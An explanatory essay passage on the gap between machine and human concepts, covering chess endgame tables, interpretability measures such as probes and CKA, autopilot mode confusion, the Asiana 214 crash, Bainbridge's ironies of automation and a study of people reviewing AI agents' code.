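Browne studied the ending and came back for a rematch later that month. This time he wasted 19 moves, the most he could waste and still win, and took the rook on move 50.

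It is hard to tell how much Browne had learned. His wasted moves fell from 27 in the first 42 moves of the first game to 19 in all of the second, and Haworth finds that Browne made progress at two stages where he had previously stalled. But Haworth also estimates that Browne's general level of competence was remarkably similar in the two games.

Browne may have been lucky as well. When several defences would last equally long, Belle apparently chose between them at random, although some were harder for a person to handle. Belle had such a choice four times in the second game, and by Haworth's model it picked the hardest move for a person only once. Haworth estimates that better choices would have been worth about 0.3 of a move. Browne had no moves to spare, so even that might have let Belle draw again.

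DavidMMIX describes the last 16 moves of Browne's win as repeated zugzwang, a chess term for a situation in which a player would be fine if they could pass, but having to move makes things worse. Browne played this phase very accurately, wasting only one of the last 15 moves by Haworth's figures. Thompson's table contained every case of zugzwang in the ending but had no category for it, so Browne had to supply the concept himself.

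Other players have since turned much of the ending into concepts. The English grandmaster John Nunn divides it into four stages. White first brings up the king and drives the enemy king towards an edge, then breaks down three defences in turn, in which the rook holds the fourth, third and second rows from the edge. The third-row defence is the hardest to break, because White has to move the queen away from a square where it seems to dominate the board. Nunn thinks players must learn this method beforehand, but they need to know how to win only two positions. Some of the lines that chess writers recommend take a few more moves than the table's, because a more systematic win is easier for a person to find. The extra moves usually don't matter.

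The ending is still difficult for people. In a 2006 game between the grandmasters Alexander Morozevich and Dmitry Jakovenko, the player with the queen had a winning position but only drew. People's errors also follow a pattern. In *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, Jansen (1992) used the table to test common rules of thumb for this ending, such as giving check. Jansen then used the results and an analysis of how people play to write a program that defended in ways more likely to mislead them. On average, people made larger errors against this program than against one that only followed the table.

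Browne's rematch and Nunn's four stages weaken the claim that a table like Thompson's must remain a mystery. Much of what it contained could be described in terms people can follow, but the table didn't include that description, and skilled players had to work it out. They also had only four pieces to study, under rules that never changed. Browne's first failure resulted in a draw, and he had time to prepare for another attempt, whereas an operator who fails to understand a plant the first time may not get a second chance.

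### Later attempts to measure the window

Michie and Johnston drew the human window as a band on a diagram but never defined its edges. One early definition was based on the idea that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. Researchers who wrote a program to learn chess endings limited each concept's definition to seven rules, give or take two.

Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" for programs made of explicit logical rules, such as "a position is won if there is a move that leads to a finished position". The window has two limits, one on how hard the rules are to learn and the other on how hard they are to use.

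They treat learning as a search through all the sets of rules that a person might consider. Suppose each rule follows one of *m* templates, has one conclusion and up to *j* conditions, and fills each of these places with one of *p* available ideas. There are then about *m* × *p*^(*j*+1) possible rules, and a set of *n* rules can take about

(*m* × *p*^(*j*+1))^*n*

forms. The number of rules is the exponent, so every extra rule multiplies the search.

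Ai and colleagues applied this to a disguised version of noughts and crosses, with four templates, two ideas and up to two conditions per rule, which gives 4 × 2³, or 32, possible rules. From the written answers of people who had learned the game, they estimated that a mixed group of online participants could manage two rules, a search of 32², or 1,024, possibilities, and that university students could manage four, or about a million possibilities. The machine's strategy for winning in three moves needed seven rules, or about 34 billion possibilities. The theory predicts that people given an explanation of such a strategy will absorb only part of it and play worse than if they had learned by themselves.

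The other limit concerns the mental effort of applying a rule, which Ai and colleagues estimate by counting the symbols a person has to keep track of. A noughts and crosses board counts as ten, one for each square and one for the board itself, and finding a single legal move on it comes to 34. They predict that learning a rule won't help unless, by this count, using it takes less effort than working out the answer from the basic rules of the game.

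The strategy for winning in two moves shows how a rule can reduce the effort of choosing a move. Without it, a player has to imagine each move and every possible reply, then check whether a win follows. The machine's rule uses the idea of a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a line with the third square empty. The player looks for a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent cannot win at once and can block only one of the pairs, so the player wins next turn. Counting pairs replaces searching through replies, much as Browne used zugzwang to avoid calculating every line.

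The theory's predictions broadly matched the results when people played the game. Explanations helped with wins in two moves and did harm with wins in three. However, Ai and colleagues used the same trials to estimate how many rules people could manage and to test the theory, which makes the match weaker evidence for the theory.

A later paper, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), suggests that teaching can bring more programs within the window. It considers how to teach people an efficient way to sort objects. The method relies on merging, or combining two sorted lists into one. A machine needed five rules to describe the method from scratch, but only three if it could treat merging as a single known step. Merging takes three rules of its own, so learning both parts takes six rules instead of five. But two searches for three rules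 are far smaller than one search for five, because the size of a search grows exponentially with the number of rules.

The window therefore depends on what a person already knows, so an experienced operator may be able to follow a program that a new one can't. It also requires rules that can be counted. Thompson's table could be treated as a list of four million very specific rules, far outside these limits. A neural network has no list of rules, so neither limit can be applied to it directly.

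## How neural networks come to use concepts that people lack

### How training creates features

A neural network is a long calculation. A network that sorts photographs starts with numbers for the colour of each pixel and passes them through a series of layers, each made up of many units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. A layer's activity is the set of numbers it passes on, and the last layer's activity gives the answer, such as "lizard".

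The weights start out random. In training, a computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the answer is from the correct one, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. After millions of these adjustments, parts of the network's activity come to track properties of the input, such as stripes or fur. Researchers call a property a feature if the network has learned to encode it in this way.

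Training tends to keep features that reduce the error, and the error depends only on the network's final answer. If people supplied the labels, the answers have to match human categories, but training favors human concepts in the intermediate steps only if they help produce the right answer.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". Researchers can read every weight and repeat every calculation exactly, yet they usually don't know how a network does its task. Readers of Thompson's chess table were in a similar position, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful about understanding networks. The table stores an answer for every position, whereas a network that does well on inputs outside its training must have captured some regularity, which a person might be able to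 describe.

### Where features and human concepts diverge

People ignore some cues that predict the right answer. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found that an image classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. A person who sees a lizard on a leaf classifies it as an animal and ignores the leaf. But if many photographs of lizards contain leaves, a leafy background is evidence that the picture shows a lizard, and the classifier will learn to use it. The classifier could still be right about most photographs, and its users might not notice that it relies on leaves until someone tests it on a lizard in a different setting, such as on a car.

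A network can also pack several features into the same units, so that no unit stands for any one of them. Suppose a layer in a heating plant's controller has only two units to encode three conditions. It could represent a leak as (1, 0), a blocked filter as (−0.5, 0.87) and a cold night as (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these pairs are evenly spaced around a circle. The next layer can test for a condition by multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in that condition's pair and adding the two results. If there is only a leak, the total is 1 for the leak and −0.5 for each of the other conditions, and replacing negative totals with zero removes the false readings.

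If the leak and the blocked filter occur together, their pairs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the test gives only about 0.5 for each. The packing therefore works well only when the conditions rarely coincide. An engineer watching the first unit would see 1 for a leak alone, −0.5 for either of the other conditions alone, and 0.5 for a leak with a blocked filter, so no label for that unit would be right.

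Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that networks generally store concepts in entangled form. Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activity as the sum of a few features chosen from a much larger set. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used one to separate the activity of 512 units in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, which people found easier to interpret than the units.

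The training goal also affects how closely a network's concepts match people's. Image classifiers commonly learn to distinguish 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog, which rewards attention to fine detail. Mehta (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained hundreds of networks on much broader categories. Networks that had to distinguish as few as eight categories matched people's judgements of similarity better than all the other models in the comparison, including leading large ones.

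Networks also differ from people in what they can sense. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes an image model and a language model that each search for the closest match to the same car. The image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, whatever its pose. Both matches are reasonable given the information each model has. The paper compares this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, where a bat perceives echoes and a tick perceives differences in warmth. Similarly, an automated plant controller receives hundreds of readings but may have no access to the smell of burning or an unfamiliar vibration.

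### Two overlapping sets of concepts

In 2022 Been Kim, a researcher at Google, drew human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. The overlap contains the concepts that people and machines seem to share, and the rest of each circle contains concepts that only one of them has. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) uses the same picture. The heating controller's nameless region of forty readings belongs in the machine's circle, outside the overlap.

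Hewitt and colleagues take their example of a concept that only the machine has from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised expert players with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and it went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern that people had not thought of. That is plausible, but AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible continuations, so the move may owe as much to calculation as to a new concept.

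Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that the concepts people and machines appear to share are really the same. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Its activity matched people's labels reasonably well but not perfectly. Hewitt and colleagues argue that calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume it agrees with their own concept even where it doesn't. They would prefer to use new words for machine concepts.

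A familiar word may be more dangerous than an unfamiliar one, because an operator who sees "high demand" on a panel has no reason to ask what it means.

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines form different concepts. Concepts also differ from person to person, and two operators may disagree about what counts as a mild night without harming the plant.

### Concepts people haven't learned and concepts they can't

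Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide the concepts that only machines have into two groups. People could learn some of them with effort and a good explanation, as chess grandmasters have done with ideas from the program AlphaZero. Others might be "alien", meaning that no explanation could make a person understand them.

Nobody knows whether alien concepts exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", whose strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a broad class of intelligent systems. The weak form is that people can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define the class precisely or argue that either form is true, but they think research into how networks work would face serious problems if the weak form were false.

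*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) takes the pessimistic view that no set of rules people can read could fully describe a large language model. Such rules would amount to an expert system, and expert systems have always been weaker than language models. But this shows only that the rules people have managed to write were weaker. Better rules may exist, and people may be able to understand a network without a complete set of rules.

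It would be hard to prove that a concept is alien, because someone might explain it later, as John Nunn did for much of the ending in Thompson's table. A concept might also be learnable but take too much memory or calculation for people to use, which would put it outside the human window.

The distinction between concepts that operators haven't learned and concepts they can't learn matters to designers, because training can help only with the first kind. It makes little difference to an operator who has three minutes to decide whether to take over.

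### Measuring the distance

Researchers can compare a network with people by giving both the same test. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Each pairing depends on the third object. Tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but if it is wine, a person may pair the milk with the wine. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes an early version of THINGS, a collection of these judgements covering 1,854 objects. The collection now holds 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people.

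The task avoids some problems with asking people to rate similarity on a scale. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that with this task, people don't have to interpret a scale in the same way, or even be aware of how similar two things seem to them. They still disagree with one another, so even the best possible model could predict only about 67 percent of the choices, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

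To get a network's choice, researchers run the three pictures through it and record the list of numbers it produces for each. They measure the similarity of each pair of pictures by multiplying the numbers in the same position on the two lists and adding up the results. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the network's odd one out.

A person and a network can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. Shown a lizard, a frog and a brick, a person may reject the brick because the others are animals, while a network may reject it because the others are green. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) tries to uncover these reasons by generating a network's choices for 24,102 images. It then finds the dimensions that best account for the network's choices and those that best account for people's, so that the two sets can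 be compared.

Another approach compares all the similarities at once. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers first centre the data by subtracting each feature's average, and then work out the similarity between every two objects in each system. If *K*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of objects *i* and *j* in one system and *L*ᵢⱼ is their similarity in the other, then

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

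where each sum runs over every combination of *i* and *j*, including each object with itself. The score is 1 if the two sets of similarities have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose a person sorts four objects only by whether they are animals, while a network encodes both that and whether they are green.

| Object | Animal (1) or plant (−1) | Green (1) or not (−1) |
|---|---|---|
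| Lizard | 1 | 1 |
| Brown dog | 1 | −1 |
| Fern | −1 | 1 |
| Red apple | −1 | −1 |

The lizard's similarities to itself, the dog, the fern and the apple are 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the person. They are 2, 0, 0 and −2 for the network, because each is the sum of the products from both columns. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the results gives 4. Each of the other three objects also gives 4, so the numerator is 16. Across all four objects, the squared similarities add up to 16 for the person and 32 for the network, so CKA is 16 / √(16 × 32), or about 0.71. If the network encoded only colour, CKA would be 0.

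This network treats the lizard as no closer to the dog than to the fern, even though its score of 0.71 looks like substantial agreement. The reason is colour, but a reader can't tell that from the score.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA also tends to rise with the size of the networks. If two networks have *d* units each and their activity on *n* inputs is random and unrelated, the score should be 0, but it will be roughly (*d*/*n*) / (1 + *d*/*n*). With 1,024 units and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.5. Deeper networks tend to score higher still, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 24 layers each, the reported score is the highest of 576.

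Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs many times, so that one network's response to a lizard might be paired with the other's response to an apple, and recalculating the score each time. They count only the part of the raw score above a threshold that shuffled scores rarely exceed. If the threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2.

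A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one known concept from a network's activity. An engineer might record the heating controller's activity on a thousand evenings, label the mild ones, and train a probe to pick them out. If the probe works on new evenings, the activity contains information about mildness.

However, the controller may not use that information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, therefore require two further tests before they call a pattern of activity a representation of something. Removing the information should make the network worse at its task, and inserting it where it doesn't belong should cause predictable mistakes. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) shows that a probe's results and a model's answers can diverge. In one family of models that read both images and text, the larger models gave better answers about a grid, even though probes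 recovered its layout from their image-reading part with only 72 percent accuracy, compared with 82 percent for the smaller models.

A probe's most serious limitation is that it finds only what its user thought to look for. The engineer might probe for mild nights, low demand and frost, find all three, and conclude that the controller divides up evenings much as an operator does. But the unnamed region of forty readings could still determine when the valve closes, and nobody would have trained a probe to find it. Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers are biased towards finding human-like concepts in networks, which makes it easy to stop looking once a probe succeeds.

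A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance, so it can find unfamiliar ones. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it assumes that only a few features are active at once and that they combine by addition. It may split up or miss a concept that the network stores in some other way. A person also has to interpret each feature it finds, using only human concepts.

### Does the gap close as models grow?

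If features reflect the structure of the world, different networks might learn the same ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and training favours simple solutions.

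Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on the widest range of tasks were the most alike. They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the language model, then counted how many matched. Better language models matched the vision models more closely.

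There is also evidence of convergence among world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will change. This makes them closer to plant controllers than image classifiers are. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tested whether parts of different models were interchangeable, and found that a simple mapping was enough to connect parts of several pairs of good models without harming their planning. Some of the convergence also seems to be towards people. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that as vision models performed better, they became more like one another and more like the human visual cortex.

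However, the agreement between pictures and captions was small. The highest score Huh and colleagues reported was 0.16 out of a possible 1, or fewer than two matches in ten, and they left open whether the rest was noise or a major difference.

Later work has narrowed the claim. When Gröger and colleagues corrected CKA for the size of the networks, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the measure based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they place them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this similarity extends beyond close neighbours to the links that join a whole collection together, but that convergence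 weakens as the comparison of distances becomes stricter.

Koepke and colleagues think that even the agreement about neighbours is mostly coarse. Image and text models apparently both group cars together, but differ on which cars are most alike. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but means that the two models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. The score fell much less for pairs of models that both worked with images, or both with text.

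*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to this whole line of research on the grounds that even close agreement on similarities would not settle what a feature represents. If the pictures of animals in a set are exactly the ones taken outdoors, a feature for "animal" and a feature for "outdoors" will produce the same similarities. We can distinguish the two features only by adding a picture that fits one and not the other, such as a dog on a sofa.

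The evidence is mixed on whether networks converge on human concepts, which is the important question for operators. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared more than 600 vision models with recordings from human and monkey brains. More training made the models better at predicting brain responses, but the gains levelled off. Training the models on brain recordings as well brought further, moderate improvements. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) found that larger image generators tended to match people's judgements of what looks natural more closely, but that larger encoders, which turn images into representations, did not reliably do so.

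*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no correlation between how well six vision models performed and how easily people could interpret their features, though six models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The features were easier to interpret when a model organised them around the same broad categories that people use, which fits Mehta's results.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. While machines were catching up with people, they were learning things people already knew. They argue that a machine that does something better than any person must know something people don't. This is persuasive for a task like Go, but a machine can also outperform people by applying familiar ideas faster and more consistently.

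The argument for convergence is weakest for the systems that operators supervise. Huh and colleagues limit it to networks that do many tasks well, and concede that a special-purpose system may find efficient shortcuts that have little to do with reality in general. A network trained to run one heating plant is such a system, so it could still sort the plant's forty readings into categories that people have no name for, even if the largest general models came to share most human concepts.

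### Training networks on human judgements

Researchers can also push a network towards human categories directly. Muttenthaler and colleagues noticed that vision models were fairly good at relating similar things, such as two breeds of dog, but poor at capturing broader relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. They tried to correct this with the THINGS judgements.

Muttenthaler and colleagues began with SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, and learned a simple adjustment to its activity that brought its odd-one-out choices closer to people's. Its accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, against a ceiling of 66.7 percent. They then used the adjusted model as a teacher, sorting more than a million photographs into 500 groups and predicting the odd one out in ten million triplets, most of which no person had ever seen. For each triplet, the teacher gave a probability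 for every possible choice, so that its predictions reflected how unsure people would be. The researchers trained several other vision models to reproduce these probabilities while keeping their weights close to the original values.

To test the results, they collected a new set of judgements, called Levels, from 473 people. Some triplets showed three different kinds of thing, some three things of the same kind, and some two of one kind and one of another. Five people judged each triplet. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority, and the last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

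| Triplet | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different kinds | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All the same kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of one kind, one of another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The largest improvement was on broad categories, where the models had been weakest. Their representations of lizards moved away from those of plants and towards those of other animals. Afterwards the models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did, which is possible because a person may have an unusual opinion about a particular triplet. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On triplets with three different kinds of thing, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

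Making the models' categories more humanlike also made the models better at unfamiliar cases. When they had to learn new categories from a single example of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify but people find easier, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Michie and Johnston, by contrast, expected designers to have to give up performance for transparency.

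It is less clear how much this would help an operator. The models learned to group things as people do, but a network can do that and still give no reason for a decision. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that their models ignore the context of a judgement, that people in different cultures may judge similarity differently, and that human judgement has flaws a machine should not copy. THINGS contains everyday objects, which thousands of people can judge. A heating plant has only a few operators, who could not provide millions of judgements about which states of the plant are alike. They could say little about the most important states, because they have rarely or never seen them.

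## How the mismatch turns into operator error

Operators use a mental model to predict what a machine will do, and trouble starts when the machine does something else.

### Three ways to misread a machine

Suppose the operator of the heating plant expects a valve to stay open and the computer closes it. The operator may not notice. If they then turn up the boiler, the extra heat has nowhere to go, and they make every later decision still believing the valve is open.

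An operator who does notice has to decide whether the computer is right. Reopening a valve that the computer closed correctly may cause the accident that closing it was meant to prevent, while leaving it closed when the computer is malfunctioning gives the fault time to grow. The operators at the Hoogovens steel mill risked the second mistake by waiting until something was clearly wrong before they intervened.

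An operator who can't tell a fault from a correct but surprising action can only choose which mistake to make more often. Suppose the computer surprises the operator 50 times a year and is right 49 of those times. If a needless override costs €1,000 and a missed fault costs €100,000, overriding every surprise costs €49,000 a year and never overriding costs €100,000. The operator should therefore override every time, even though 49 of the 50 overrides are needless. If a missed fault costs only €20,000, never overriding is cheaper. An operator who understood the computer's reasons could avoid both costs.

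Operators who repeatedly see the computer turn out to be right become more inclined to leave it alone. Over-reliance means accepting what a machine does when the operator should have checked or rejected it.

### An autopilot with four modes

A mode is a state of an automated system that changes how it responds to the same input. Mode confusion occurs when the system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, analyses a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in flight simulators. A simplified version of the autopilot has four modes:

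| Mode | What the aircraft does | Next mode if the pilot sets a new climb rate | Next mode when the aircraft nears the chosen altitude | Next mode when it reaches that altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free climb | Climbs indefinitely | Free climb | Free climb | Free climb |
| Limited climb | Climbs towards a chosen altitude | Limited climb | Levelling | Hold |
| Levelling | Eases into level flight | **Free climb** | Levelling | Hold |
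| Hold | Stays level | Free climb | Hold | Hold |

The pilot presses a button to change from free climb to limited climb. The autopilot enters levelling by itself.

A pilot might reasonably manage with three modes: free climb, limited climb and hold. This simpler model merges levelling with limited climb, because in both cases the aircraft is going to stop at the chosen altitude. The pilot expects a new climb rate to change only how quickly it gets there. The two versions agree for a while:

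| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Free climb | Free climb |
| Pilot sets an altitude limit | Limited climb | Limited climb |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling | Limited climb (which includes levelling) |
| Pilot sets a new climb rate | Free climb | Limited climb |
| Aircraft reaches the altitude | Free climb | Hold |

The pilot's mental model becomes wrong when the pilot sets the new climb rate, but the aircraft does nothing unexpected until it climbs through the altitude where it should have leveled off.

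In the simulator, the captain had set a limit of 5,000 feet. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched to levelling, and a tenth of a second later the captain turned a wheel to climb at about 4,000 feet a minute. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," and eventually levelled off at about 5,500. The limit had armed, but the captain had cancelled it. The captain noticed the problem late and mistook the autopilot's normal behaviour for a fault.

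According to Rushby, the only sign of the vulnerable state was a small display window that had changed from "ALT" to blank. Nobody could have read it in a tenth of a second, but the aircraft still had roughly 900 feet to climb, which takes about 14 seconds at the new rate. A clear warning could therefore have given the captain time to restore the limit.

### When a simpler model is good enough

A mental model can leave out a great deal and still be adequate, as long as it never predicts the wrong mode. Rushby tests this by writing down the machine and the mental model as two sets of modes and rules, then running them side by side on the same events. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who study the formal design of human-machine interfaces, proposed a similar condition, which requires the machine and the mental model to agree only on the distinctions that matter to the operator's task.

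Let *f*(*m*) be the mode in the operator's model that stands for machine mode *m*. Let *T*(*m*, *e*) be the machine's next mode after event *e*, and let *U* give the next mode in the operator's model. If the two start in matching modes, the operator's model is adequate when

*f*(*T*(*m*, *e*)) = *U*(*f*(*m*), *e*)

for every mode *m* the machine can reach and every event *e*. In words, the operator's prediction has to match what the machine really does, once we describe the result in the operator's simpler terms. If this holds for every single step, no sequence of steps can lead the operator astray.

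The autopilot fails the test when *m* is levelling and *e* is a new climb rate, because the left side gives free climb and the right side gives limited climb. An operator can safely treat two modes as the same only if every event leads from both of them to modes that the operator also treats as the same.

Rushby gave both descriptions to a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events. It found the captain's mistake in 0.24 seconds. Rushby then tried a repair that other researchers had suggested. The program found that choosing hold now cancelled the altitude limit, which the pilot's model did not predict. Correcting that exposed another surprise from pressing the limit button a second time. The two descriptions agreed only after a further change.

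Rushby also simulated a forgetful pilot by randomly changing the pilot's belief about whether the limit was armed. With the repaired autopilot, a light showing whether it was armed was enough to prevent surprises, as long as the pilot checked the light before every action. But a pilot may not look at the light, and Rushby's method doesn't model limits on attention. Rushby also doesn't know whether the description of the autopilot matches the real one.

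The captain's problem was a mild mismatch. The captain's model lacked a distinction that the autopilot's behaviour depended on, but one sentence could have supplied it: changing the climb rate while the aircraft is levelling off cancels the limit.

The heating computer's nameless region of forty readings is harder to deal with. It acts like an extra mode that no manual lists. The operator's idea of "a mild night" covers evenings both inside and outside the region, so the same small change in demand may close the valve on one mild evening but not on another. The formal condition still applies, but an engineer can't test the operator's model against modes that nobody has identified.

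Rushby suggests measuring a system's complexity by the simplest mental model an operator could use to keep track of it. If even that model needs many modes, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably. Rushby's measure is close to Michie's human window, but it measures how hard a machine is to predict instead of how hard its reasoning is to follow.

### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

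On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died and 49 were seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The aircraft was too high as it approached the runway, so the pilot selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed" to descend faster. But the aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so the autopilot started a climb. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

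At 500 feet the speed had fallen to 137 knots, which was correct for landing, but the engines were still idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute. At that rate it was 25 seconds from the ground. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not try to abort the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

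The NTSB concluded that the pilot's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic" led to the accidental loss of speed control. In effect, the pilot treated two autothrottle modes as one. Informa Markets, a trade publisher, explains that the pilot expected the autothrottle to control the speed and did not know that it would stop doing so in one of its modes.

The autothrottle logic also depended on the flight directors, the displays that show each pilot where to steer. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed. The usual practice at Asiana was to turn both off and then turn one back on, but on this flight at least one stayed on at all times.

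A plain statement that the autothrottle was no longer controlling speed would probably have been enough to save the aircraft. The pilots could also have discovered the problem more simply from the airspeed on their instruments, which they understood. The NTSB attributed their poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The expectancy could have come from the faulty mental model, because a pilot who thinks the automation is controlling speed has less reason to watch the airspeed.

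The mismatch therefore explains how the speed control turned off better than it explains why three pilots let the speed keep falling. The NTSB's causes and contributing factors also include the mishandled descent, the late attempt to abort the landing, weak supervision by the instructor, and inadequate descriptions of the automation in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Boeing denied that the automation had contributed to the crash, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

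### Bainbridge's ironies

Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible. The NTSB thought the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had had more practice flying the 777 by hand. Bainbridge had described this problem thirty years earlier. Automation takes away the easy parts of a job and leaves people with the parts designers didn't know how to automate, so operators get the hardest cases with the least practice.

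Bainbridge compares how experienced operators and beginners move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature. An experienced operator gets it there smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. This operator has usually taken over because something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. When the process starts to swing, the operator has difficulty telling whether the fault or their own corrections are responsible.

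Knowledge fades in a similar way, and people learn little about a process from classroom lessons without practice. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Some operators seem to have felt the loss. At one plant, they would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

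People are also bad at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The best automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they give their operators the least to do.

None of this depends on a difference in concepts. Suppose the heating computer follows one rule, to close the valve when the pressure passes a limit, and the operator knows the rule and agrees with it. After five quiet years the computer fails, and the operator has to control the pressure by hand. They still understand the rule perfectly, but they are out of practice, so they correct too much and too late, and a pipe bursts.

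Bainbridge recommends letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. But nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and written procedures can't cover every case. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then depend on them to supply intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation. *The ironies of human factors* extends this irony to the whole field. Engineers use training, procedures and automation to reduce variation in how people work, although few of these measures would succeed if people didn't vary their work to suit the situation.

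### Do people catch an AI's mistakes?

Recent experiments with AI agents, which carry out a task by themselves and hand over the result, show how often people mistake a fault for correct behaviour. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

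They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. The time they spent was a better guide to success, averaging 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others.

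Programming expertise seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may also have briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

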